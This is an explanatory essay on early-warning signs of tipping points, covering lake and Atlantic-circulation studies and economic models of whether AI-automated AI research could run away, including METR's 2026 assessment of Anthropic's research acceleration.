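Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested these signs by pushing a real lake into a different state, changing its fish rather than its phosphorus. They used the six-acre Peter Lake and kept nearby Paul Lake as a control, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Both lakes are in Michigan's Upper Peninsula (Seekell, 2023).

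Small fish that eat water fleas dominated Peter Lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. Bass eat small fish, so the team expected that adding more would reduce the small fish, let larger water fleas take over and make the amount of algae fluctuate. They added 42 adults in three batches. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young bass. The team left Paul Lake alone, where adult bass already dominated. Both lakes had the same weather, so a signal in Peter Lake alone was unlikely to come from a storm or a hot spell.

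Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The team also took daily readings and calculated the warning signs over the preceding 28 days.

| Date | Peter Lake |
|---|---|
| July 2008 | The team adds 12 bass |
| Late 2008 | Slow swings in chlorophyll gain strength relative to fast ones |
| June and July 2009 | The team adds 30 more bass |
| July 2009 | The recovery rate is near zero for most of the month, and the correlation between readings is near 1 |
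| Most of 2009 and early 2010 | Variance is high, at times far above Paul Lake's |
| Up to late July 2010 | The recovery rate is again near zero |
| Mid-August 2010 | Small fish, water fleas and chlorophyll are at levels similar to Paul Lake's |

The signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but Carpenter and colleagues say the transition was already under way when they detected the signs. They did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped the transition.

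The researchers made conditions as favorable as they could for detecting warning signs. They changed the lake slowly relative to the lifespan of its algae, sampled often, and kept a second lake as a control. They expected warnings to fail where change is fast or measurements are poor. The experiment is good evidence that the signs can appear in a real ecosystem, but one treated lake and one control are too few to show how often they appear when no collapse is coming.

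### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. Salt helps it sink, which creates a positive feedback. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so the surface water there becomes lighter and sinks less readily, and the circulation weakens further. Global warming also makes the surface water lighter, by heating it and by adding meltwater from ice. A collapse would change the climate of much of the world, especially north-western Europe.

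Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) therefore used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature.

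Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the circulation is approaching the standard kind of tipping point, in which a valley flattens and disappears, and that a steady push began at some date. In their model, the square of the recovery rate then falls in a straight line. They estimated the recovery rate from the variance and correlation in a moving window of about fifty years, and extended the line until it reached zero. The decline started in 1924 and reached zero in 2057. A second method fitted the whole model directly to the monthly temperatures, without a moving window, and gave 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. These figures include a correction from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025), in *Author Correction*, which fixed a code error that had shifted the estimate by eight years.

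The estimated collapse date depends on how the researchers removed global warming. Subtracting it once instead of twice moves the estimate to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. They subtracted it twice because that agreed best with other estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. They also acknowledged that a collapse might be only partial, and that their range holds only if the model is approximately correct.

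The observed part of their line, which runs from 1924 to 2057, contains only a modest change. A fifty-year window ending in 2020 is centred on 1995, when the variance on that line is about 46% above its starting value. The rest of the approach, including the steep final rise in variance, is extrapolation.

### The reply

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested three methods of dating a tipping point, including the one that gave 2065. They first applied the methods to 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip, so a correct method would give no tipping date. The records contained a downward trend and random disturbances that became more persistent over time, as natural disturbances can.

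| Method | Share of records given a tipping date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in correlation | about three quarters |
| Extend the trend in recovery rate, allowing for persistent disturbances | about half |
| Fit the tipping model directly, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did | all |

The middle figure is less bad than it looks. When the recovery rate isn't changing, random error makes the estimated trend point towards zero about half the time, but most of those trends would fail an ordinary test of statistical significance. The last figure is more damaging, because a method that assumes a tipping point can't show that there isn't one.

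Ben-Yami and colleagues then examined real ocean data, using three standard collections of sea surface temperatures that fill the gaps in early records differently. In the collection that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, the gap-filling damps variation in periods with few measurements, so some of the later rise in variance is artificial. With the 2023 definition of the temperature signal, the estimated date of collapse ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s, depending on the collection. With other definitions, it went beyond 4700. In some cases, almost a quarter of the estimates from one collection were infinite. They summarise the range as 2050 to infinity.

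They also objected to the time scale. The fitted model implies that disturbances to the circulation fade over about four months, whereas climate models show its strongest variations over 5 to 100 years. By the error formula above, if disturbances fade over four months, a fifty-year window gives the variance to within about 11%, so a 46% rise would stand out. If they fade over five years, the error would be about 45%, and the same rise could easily be chance.

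Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen cited the close fit between their simple model and the temperatures as support for the date. Ben-Yami and colleagues tested this by fitting the simple model to artificial records from a slightly more realistic ocean model that has a tipping point. The simple model fitted those records about as well but gave dates that were too early.

The critics accept that the circulation may be losing stability. One of them, Niels Boers, had reported warning signs in 2021, and the group maintains that slower recovery remains detectable after allowing for errors in the data. But the critics have the better case on the date, because slower recovery shows only that a system has become less stable, while a predicted date depends on the decline continuing to a threshold.

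### New signals and new doubts

Direct measurements haven't settled whether the circulation is weakening. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that the record since 2004 has a slight downward trend of marginal statistical significance, and that detecting a long-term trend probably takes 30 to 70 years of measurements. Detecting statistical warning signs of collapse may take longer. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that these signs gave up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

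Some researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the physics of the current. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum beforehand. Reconstructions suggest that the real ocean is heading the same way, but they don't show when a collapse would occur. In a simulation from van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, on the American coast, jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north there since 1993, but a drift is much weaker evidence of a coming collapse than a jump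 would be.

The Atlantic overturning circulation may also collapse in more than one way. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) built a simple model in which water sinks in two northern regions, each with its own tipping point. Trends in the model's warning signs varied with what was measured, which made it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse would follow, and when.

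Climate model results have meanwhile become more alarming. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June 2026, cites the UN climate panel's finding that none of the latest generation of models showed an abrupt collapse this century. But when modellers extended the runs to 2300, the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. Sybren Drijfhout, who led that work, and Alejandra Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the models collapse too easily, because some warm too much in response to greenhouse gases and the measurements show no clear trend. They claim only that nobody has checked each step, not that the models are probably wrong.

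When the circulation collapses in these models, the deep mixing of surface water in the north fails first, over 20 to 30 years. The deep circulation takes 50 to 100 years to shut down because dense water already at depth keeps it going. The circulation can then stay weak for centuries, but modellers don't know whether the change is permanent.

### Tipping by chance

A random disturbance can also push a system out of its valley before the valley disappears. If the valley's shape isn't changing, the recovery rate isn't changing either, so there is no slowing down to detect.

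The chance of a random escape depends steeply on the depth of the valley that holds the system in its current state. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model, the average wait for an escape is proportional to exp(2D/σ²), where D is that depth and σ is the strength of the noise. With the values they fitted to the Atlantic, the average wait is about a million years when the threshold is 60 years away, about 4,000 years when it is 40 years away, and about 60 years when it is 20 years away. With a fifty-year window, the rise in variance can be detected reliably only in the last 60 years or so before the threshold, and in the last 20 the system may tip at any time. Even if their model is right, the warning is both detectable and useful for only about forty years.

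Castellana, Baars and colleagues (2019) studied how random changes in the atmosphere could tip the Atlantic circulation out of its current state, in *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation*. They found that partial and full collapses have different probabilities, so which one happens may depend on chance as well as on how hard the circulation is pushed.

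### Tipping because the push is too fast

Some systems can adapt to almost any change if it comes slowly enough. Picture a ball in a valley that slides sideways without changing shape. Let y be the position of the ball relative to the valley and r the speed at which the valley moves:

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

When r is 0, the ball rests at y = −1, the ridge is at y = 1, and the recovery rate is 2. At r = 0.75, the ball lags behind and rests at −0.5, with the ridge at 0.5. Above r = 1, it has no resting place and goes over the ridge. This happens because of the valley's speed rather than its position, since the valley would be as deep as ever if it stopped at any moment.

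van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found this behaviour in a full climate model. They raised carbon dioxide to about four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds, measured in parts per million (ppm):

| Rise in carbon dioxide | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm a year | Still stable at 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm a year | Collapse begins at 2.0°C |
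| 5 ppm a year | Collapse begins at 2.0°C |

The actual rise in CO2 has recently averaged 2.6 ppm a year. Fast warming stops surface water from sinking because the surface becomes less dense before the deep ocean does, whereas under slow warming both become less dense together and surface water can still sink. If the real ocean works this way, the usual threshold estimate of 4°C of warming (range 1.4 to 8°C) leaves out the rate of warming, which matters as much as the temperature.

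The result comes from a single model. The team had to add a constant flow of fresh water to the North Atlantic to make up for the model's errors, which left the simulated circulation weaker than the real one, at about 13 million cubic metres a second instead of 17 million. The temperatures may therefore be wrong for the real ocean, even if speed matters there too.

A fast push also delays the usual warning signs. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated a system 10,000 times as it was pushed rapidly past its threshold. Variance and correlation, measured across all the runs, rose sharply only long after the system had crossed. An observer with a single record has a harder task, because they must first remove the underlying trend, which also removes much of the signal. Lohmann notes that in several larger models, the strength of the circulation shows no statistical warning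 before a collapse.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose only one innocent person in 10,000 would match the evidence in a criminal case. In a city of a million people, about a hundred innocent people would match, so a match alone doesn't make a defendant almost certainly guilty. A prosecutor who tells a jury that it does has confused the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

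The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued in 2012 that research on early warnings is open to the same mistake. Researchers often test a warning sign on past cases chosen because they ended in collapse. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes are about to tip, and that the sign appears in nine of those 10 and in 99 of the other 990. A researcher who studies only the lakes that tipped will report a success rate of 90%, but a manager watching all 1,000 will get 108 alarms, of which nine, or 8%, are correct.

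Boettiger and Hastings also showed that studying only systems that collapsed can create false warning signs. They simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, without any loss of stability, and looked only at the ones that had tipped. The usual warning signs appeared more often than they should have. To tip by chance, a system needs a run of disturbances in the same direction, and it moves slowly near the boundary between the two states, where the forces pushing it either way are weak. In a record that ends when the system tips, this shows up as rising variance and correlation. The physicists who searched for patterns before famous market crashes chose their cases in the same way.

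Carpenter and colleagues avoided this error because they chose their lake before anything had happened to it. Repeating the experiment in many lakes, with an equal number of control lakes, would directly measure the rates of false and missed alarms. Researchers can't do this for the Atlantic, because there is only one and nobody has measured it through a collapse. Lohmann points out that climate scientists, unlike forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes, can't easily check their methods against earlier events of the kind they want to predict. For now, the rates of false alarms come from models like those of Ben-Yami and colleagues, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the models.

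## The condition under which AI research by AI would run away

Nobody has watched AI research run away, so, as with the Atlantic circulation, nobody can check warning signs against earlier cases. But the AI research loop has fewer parts than an ocean. More research produces better software, which may in turn do more research. Economists have written down the condition under which this loop would run away and are trying to measure its terms, as Fermi's group did with neutrons. I. J. Good's 1965 argument assumed that the condition was met.

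The debate is mostly about software because AI systems could improve it without waiting for new chips. In a report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI systems that can do every part of AI research. They argue that labs could soon run orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers. They then ask whether there would be a software intelligence explosion, their term for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

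### Returns above and below 1

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much a given quantity of computing can achieve. When S doubles, developers need half the computing for the same result. Let R be research input, the total effort that goes into finding improvements. Then

growth rate of S = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when research input rises, and is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

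While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S lets twice as many of them run, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate then varies as S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means the returns parameter, r = λ/β, must be above a threshold of 1.

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

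| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years | never |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If r is 1.2 and λ is only 0.5, ten doublings take 3.9 years and the infinite series of doublings takes 8.9 years.

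The initial speed-up, meaning the jump in pace when AI first takes over the research, matters too. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this loop with the initial speed-up as a separate parameter. If it were tenfold, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about 15 months even at r = 0.8, although progress would be slowing the whole time.

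The infinite series for r = 1.2 also requires doubling times to shrink towards zero, but training a new model can take months. If no doubling can take less than three months, acceleration stops at the seventh doubling, and efficiency then grows at a steady sixteenfold a year. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of one feedback cycle a neglected parameter and argues that growth towards an infinite value is harder to reach than recent economic models imply.

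### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from periods when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate, research input must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the equation, R^λ·S^(−β) then stays constant, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Therefore

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. A 7% error in either rate could put r below the threshold of 1.

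Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied five kinds of software. Their best data were for computer chess, where they estimated r at about 0.83. Eth and Davidson compared progress in several fields with the growing number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI. The table combines the results of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho with Tadepalli's list of published estimates. The ranges don't all express the same degree of confidence.

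| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | – | 0.25–3.10 |
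| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These rows are not ten independent measurements. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

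Most of the ranges contain 1, partly because researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. One of Tadepalli's sources tracks the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which fell 3.2-fold a year. In another, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of size. Dividing each rate of improvement by the same growth in research staff gives an r of about 1.4 from the first source and about 0.1 from the size-independent gain in the second.

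The lower figure may be more accurate for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, since training runs would stop growing. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs may have found improvements suited to bigger runs because their runs were getting bigger. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for improvements that don't depend on bigger runs.

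Research input is also hard to measure. A headcount gives the same weight to a junior programmer and a leading scientist, and may include sales staff. When software and research effort both rise smoothly, it is difficult to show that one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of effort on progress in computer chess, but they considered the evidence weak because they could not correct for reverse causation, such as progress attracting more programmers. They also warned that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns for chess substantially.

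### Experiments need chips

The equation treats research as a single quantity, but AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need many chips. Better software can increase the number of artificial researchers without adding chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, thousands of extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and computing, and computing stays fixed:

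| Increase in researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit, which in this example is twice the original effort. A lab that had only doubled its researchers could hardly tell the three cases apart.

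Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the threshold. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research effort. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

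They then estimated σ from how much computing labs buy per researcher. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so if the two are easy to substitute for each other, labs should have bought far more of it. They calculated a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A value that high would remove the objection.

Their second calculation replaced raw computing with the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. The largest models grew so fast that such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even as computing got cheaper. The same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

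Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

Eth and Davidson answer the chip objection by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if experiments can stay the same size, but not if researchers must test ideas on models close to the largest. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms increase the effective size of the largest training run by the same factor, so experiments near that size would need as much compute as before.

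A rule from 2026 falls between these extremes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, uses Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research varies roughly as labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Here σ equals 1, so with computing fixed, r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for research to run away. In the table, only the central estimate for language models exceeds that figure, and only slightly.

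Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and focuses on another possible bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do. He sets σ between research tasks at about 0.61, so unautomated tasks hold back the rest. A runaway then requires both that automated work become cheaper fast enough and that AI take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the second condition from METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. This gives returns of 3.45 for the second condition, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, which he cautions is not the probability of an explosion.

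### How strong is the loop now?

The returns parameter describes a future in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it now, so a gain in software efficiency adds less to research input than it would in that future. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's feedback loop by multiplying three effects: how much research improves software efficiency, how much efficiency improves the ability of AI models, and how much that ability adds to research.

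They set the first link at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that one more point on the index requires software to be about 15% more efficient. With the first link at 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

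The estimate for the third link compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point over the 16 points, which makes the loop gain about 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold for the loop gain to reach the threshold.

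Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also measures the productivity of researchers rather than the speed of research as a whole. If Greenblatt's rule is right, making researchers four times as productive speeds up research only 2.1-fold when computing power is fixed. That speedup is about 5% per point, which gives a loop gain of roughly 0.3.

The gain appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the paper's economists, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

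However, a gain above 1 might not last. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code is already half as efficient as it can be, its efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements might also be concentrated in tasks that are easy to check, without reaching the rest of the economy.

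Other feedback loops could make up for a weak one in software. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In the version of the model that includes these loops, all the strengths add up, as the gains of climate feedbacks do, so together the loops could pass the threshold. But the loops through money and chips are slower than the one through software.

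Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he calculated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If this factor applies to the loop gain, the present gain is 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress people would make without it. A gain of 0.6 would multiply that progress by 2.5.

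Naam supports his scepticism with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks that its models completed without help 80% of the time would have taken a person about 15 minutes. Based on general test scores, he would have expected one of OpenAI's models to complete tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long, at the same rate. He acknowledges that the research tasks differ from those in the general tests.

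How large this shortfall looks depends on the measure used. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each doubling of task length corresponds to about five points on the Epoch index. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so it corresponds to about 20 points, slightly more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The same problem affects any claim that a loop must be several times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of a single link depends on the scale used for ability, but the product of all the links in the loop does not. A factor of 5 to 10 is therefore meaningful only if it applies to the whole loop.

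The length of task that AI can do alone also indicates how close AI is to taking over research, but it doesn't indicate what the returns would be afterwards. This length is more relevant to Tadepalli's second condition, which depends on how fast it grows. Naam reports that OpenAI's July results were similar to the average for all seven months. If AI's ability to do real research grows much more slowly than its test results, Tadepalli's figure of 3.45 is too high.

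Smith says he is agnostic because Naam's case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions". Naam writes that he could be wrong and that better data are needed. Naam's and Cunningham's figures both place the loop still below the threshold in 2026, but at very different distances from it.

### Locating the threshold in advance

The threshold depends on the whole feedback loop, so no test score marks it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one used for infectious diseases, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. This number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1.

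Under the software equation, the crossing could be hard to notice. With r at 1.02 and λ at 1, the tenth doubling takes only about 12% less time than the first. If doublings take about six months, researchers would need five years of records to see that change, and normal variation could easily hide it.

Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating the loop's gain repeatedly and extrapolating to the point where it reaches 1. Fermi's group did much the same with its pile, but it used the same instrument every night and could stop adding layers. Estimates of the current gain in AI research range from about 0.1 to 0.6, largely because researchers use different methods. Until they agree on the current gain, they can't predict when it will reach 1. They also can't say whether full automation would push it past that threshold, since estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

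Tadepalli calculated that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model explodes, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The model explodes in none of the cases in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Cunningham and Whitfill instead regard the effect of more capable AI on the pace of research as the most uncertain link. Tadepalli's calculation can't settle that disagreement, because his model leaves out experiments.

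Both papers nevertheless call for better data on efficiency, which labs could provide from their own records. Outsiders have little information about the computing used to train models since 2024. The most useful figure would be the rate of improvement for training runs of a fixed size, because it would show how much progress remains when the amount of hardware stops growing.

That figure would still leave σ unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and computing each research team gets, and note that AI agents would be cheaper labour than people. A lab would learn little about σ by doubling the number of agents, as the σ table shows. With ten times as many agents on the same chips, research effort should rise about 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 3.2-fold if it is 1, a difference large enough for a lab to measure.

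## What was measured and forecast about AI-accelerated research in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic let outsiders see some of its records in the summer of 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, headcounts and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen key employees, according to METR's own summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

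In a report published on 5 November, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the opening of the report in German.

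Employees told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, though some signs suggested that AI would soon contribute more on its own. People still led the research, so the feedback loop METR studied depended on them, unlike the one I. J. Good described.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

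METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Its judgement is therefore more credible than a company's own, but readers still have to take most of the reasoning on trust.

### How METR got its ratio

The benchmark result is more precise than METR's overall judgement. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

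hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, describes how Anthropic builds the index. The company combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, using item response theory, a technique from exam design. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between the two. A model can therefore have a place on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots ability against time, fits a line made of two straight pieces, and divides the slope of the second piece by the slope of the first.

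Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its best models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, were improving by about 13.6 points a year. If that was the old rate, a rate 1.9 times as fast would be about 26 points a year.

A single good model can produce much of such a ratio. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Suppose this was a one-off jump halfway through the twelve months after October 2025, with progress at the old rate before and after it. A line that starts on the old trend in October 2025 and is fitted to evenly spaced scores over those twelve months would have a slope of about 20 points a year, roughly 1.5 times the old rate, even though there had been no lasting acceleration.

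The unreleased models help to rule this out. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document it published with that model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs ended between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still show one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. His argument is the stronger one if the internal models' scores are right.

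Even the Mythos step was far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required to count a jump as a discontinuity. A doubled pace would increase the rate of growth but would not itself be a discontinuity.

The two-piece line also doesn't show how the pace changed after the bend. Anthropic's pace may have nearly doubled in October 2025 and then stayed constant. Or it may have climbed steadily from the old rate, in which case an average of 1.9 times that rate over the year would mean that it had reached 2.8 times by the end. A strengthening feedback loop would produce the second pattern. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the public index, handles this problem by fitting several curves to its data, including a straight line, a line with a single breakpoint, and various smoothly accelerating curves. It accepts a breakpoint only if the better fit justifies the extra parameters.

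The ratio depends just as much on the earlier rate. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also cautions that the acceleration may not extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade to messier work, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

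### When the metric makes the jump

A single benchmark can show a sudden jump while the underlying ability grows steadily, and combining many benchmarks avoids this problem. Researchers debated such jumps for several years under the name "emergent abilities."

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If many abilities were like this, developers would keep crossing thresholds they could not foresee.

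Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer, gets each digit right with the same probability, and scores a point only if all ten are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
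| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Researchers who count correct digits see steady improvement, while those who count correct answers see almost none for a long time and then a steep rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

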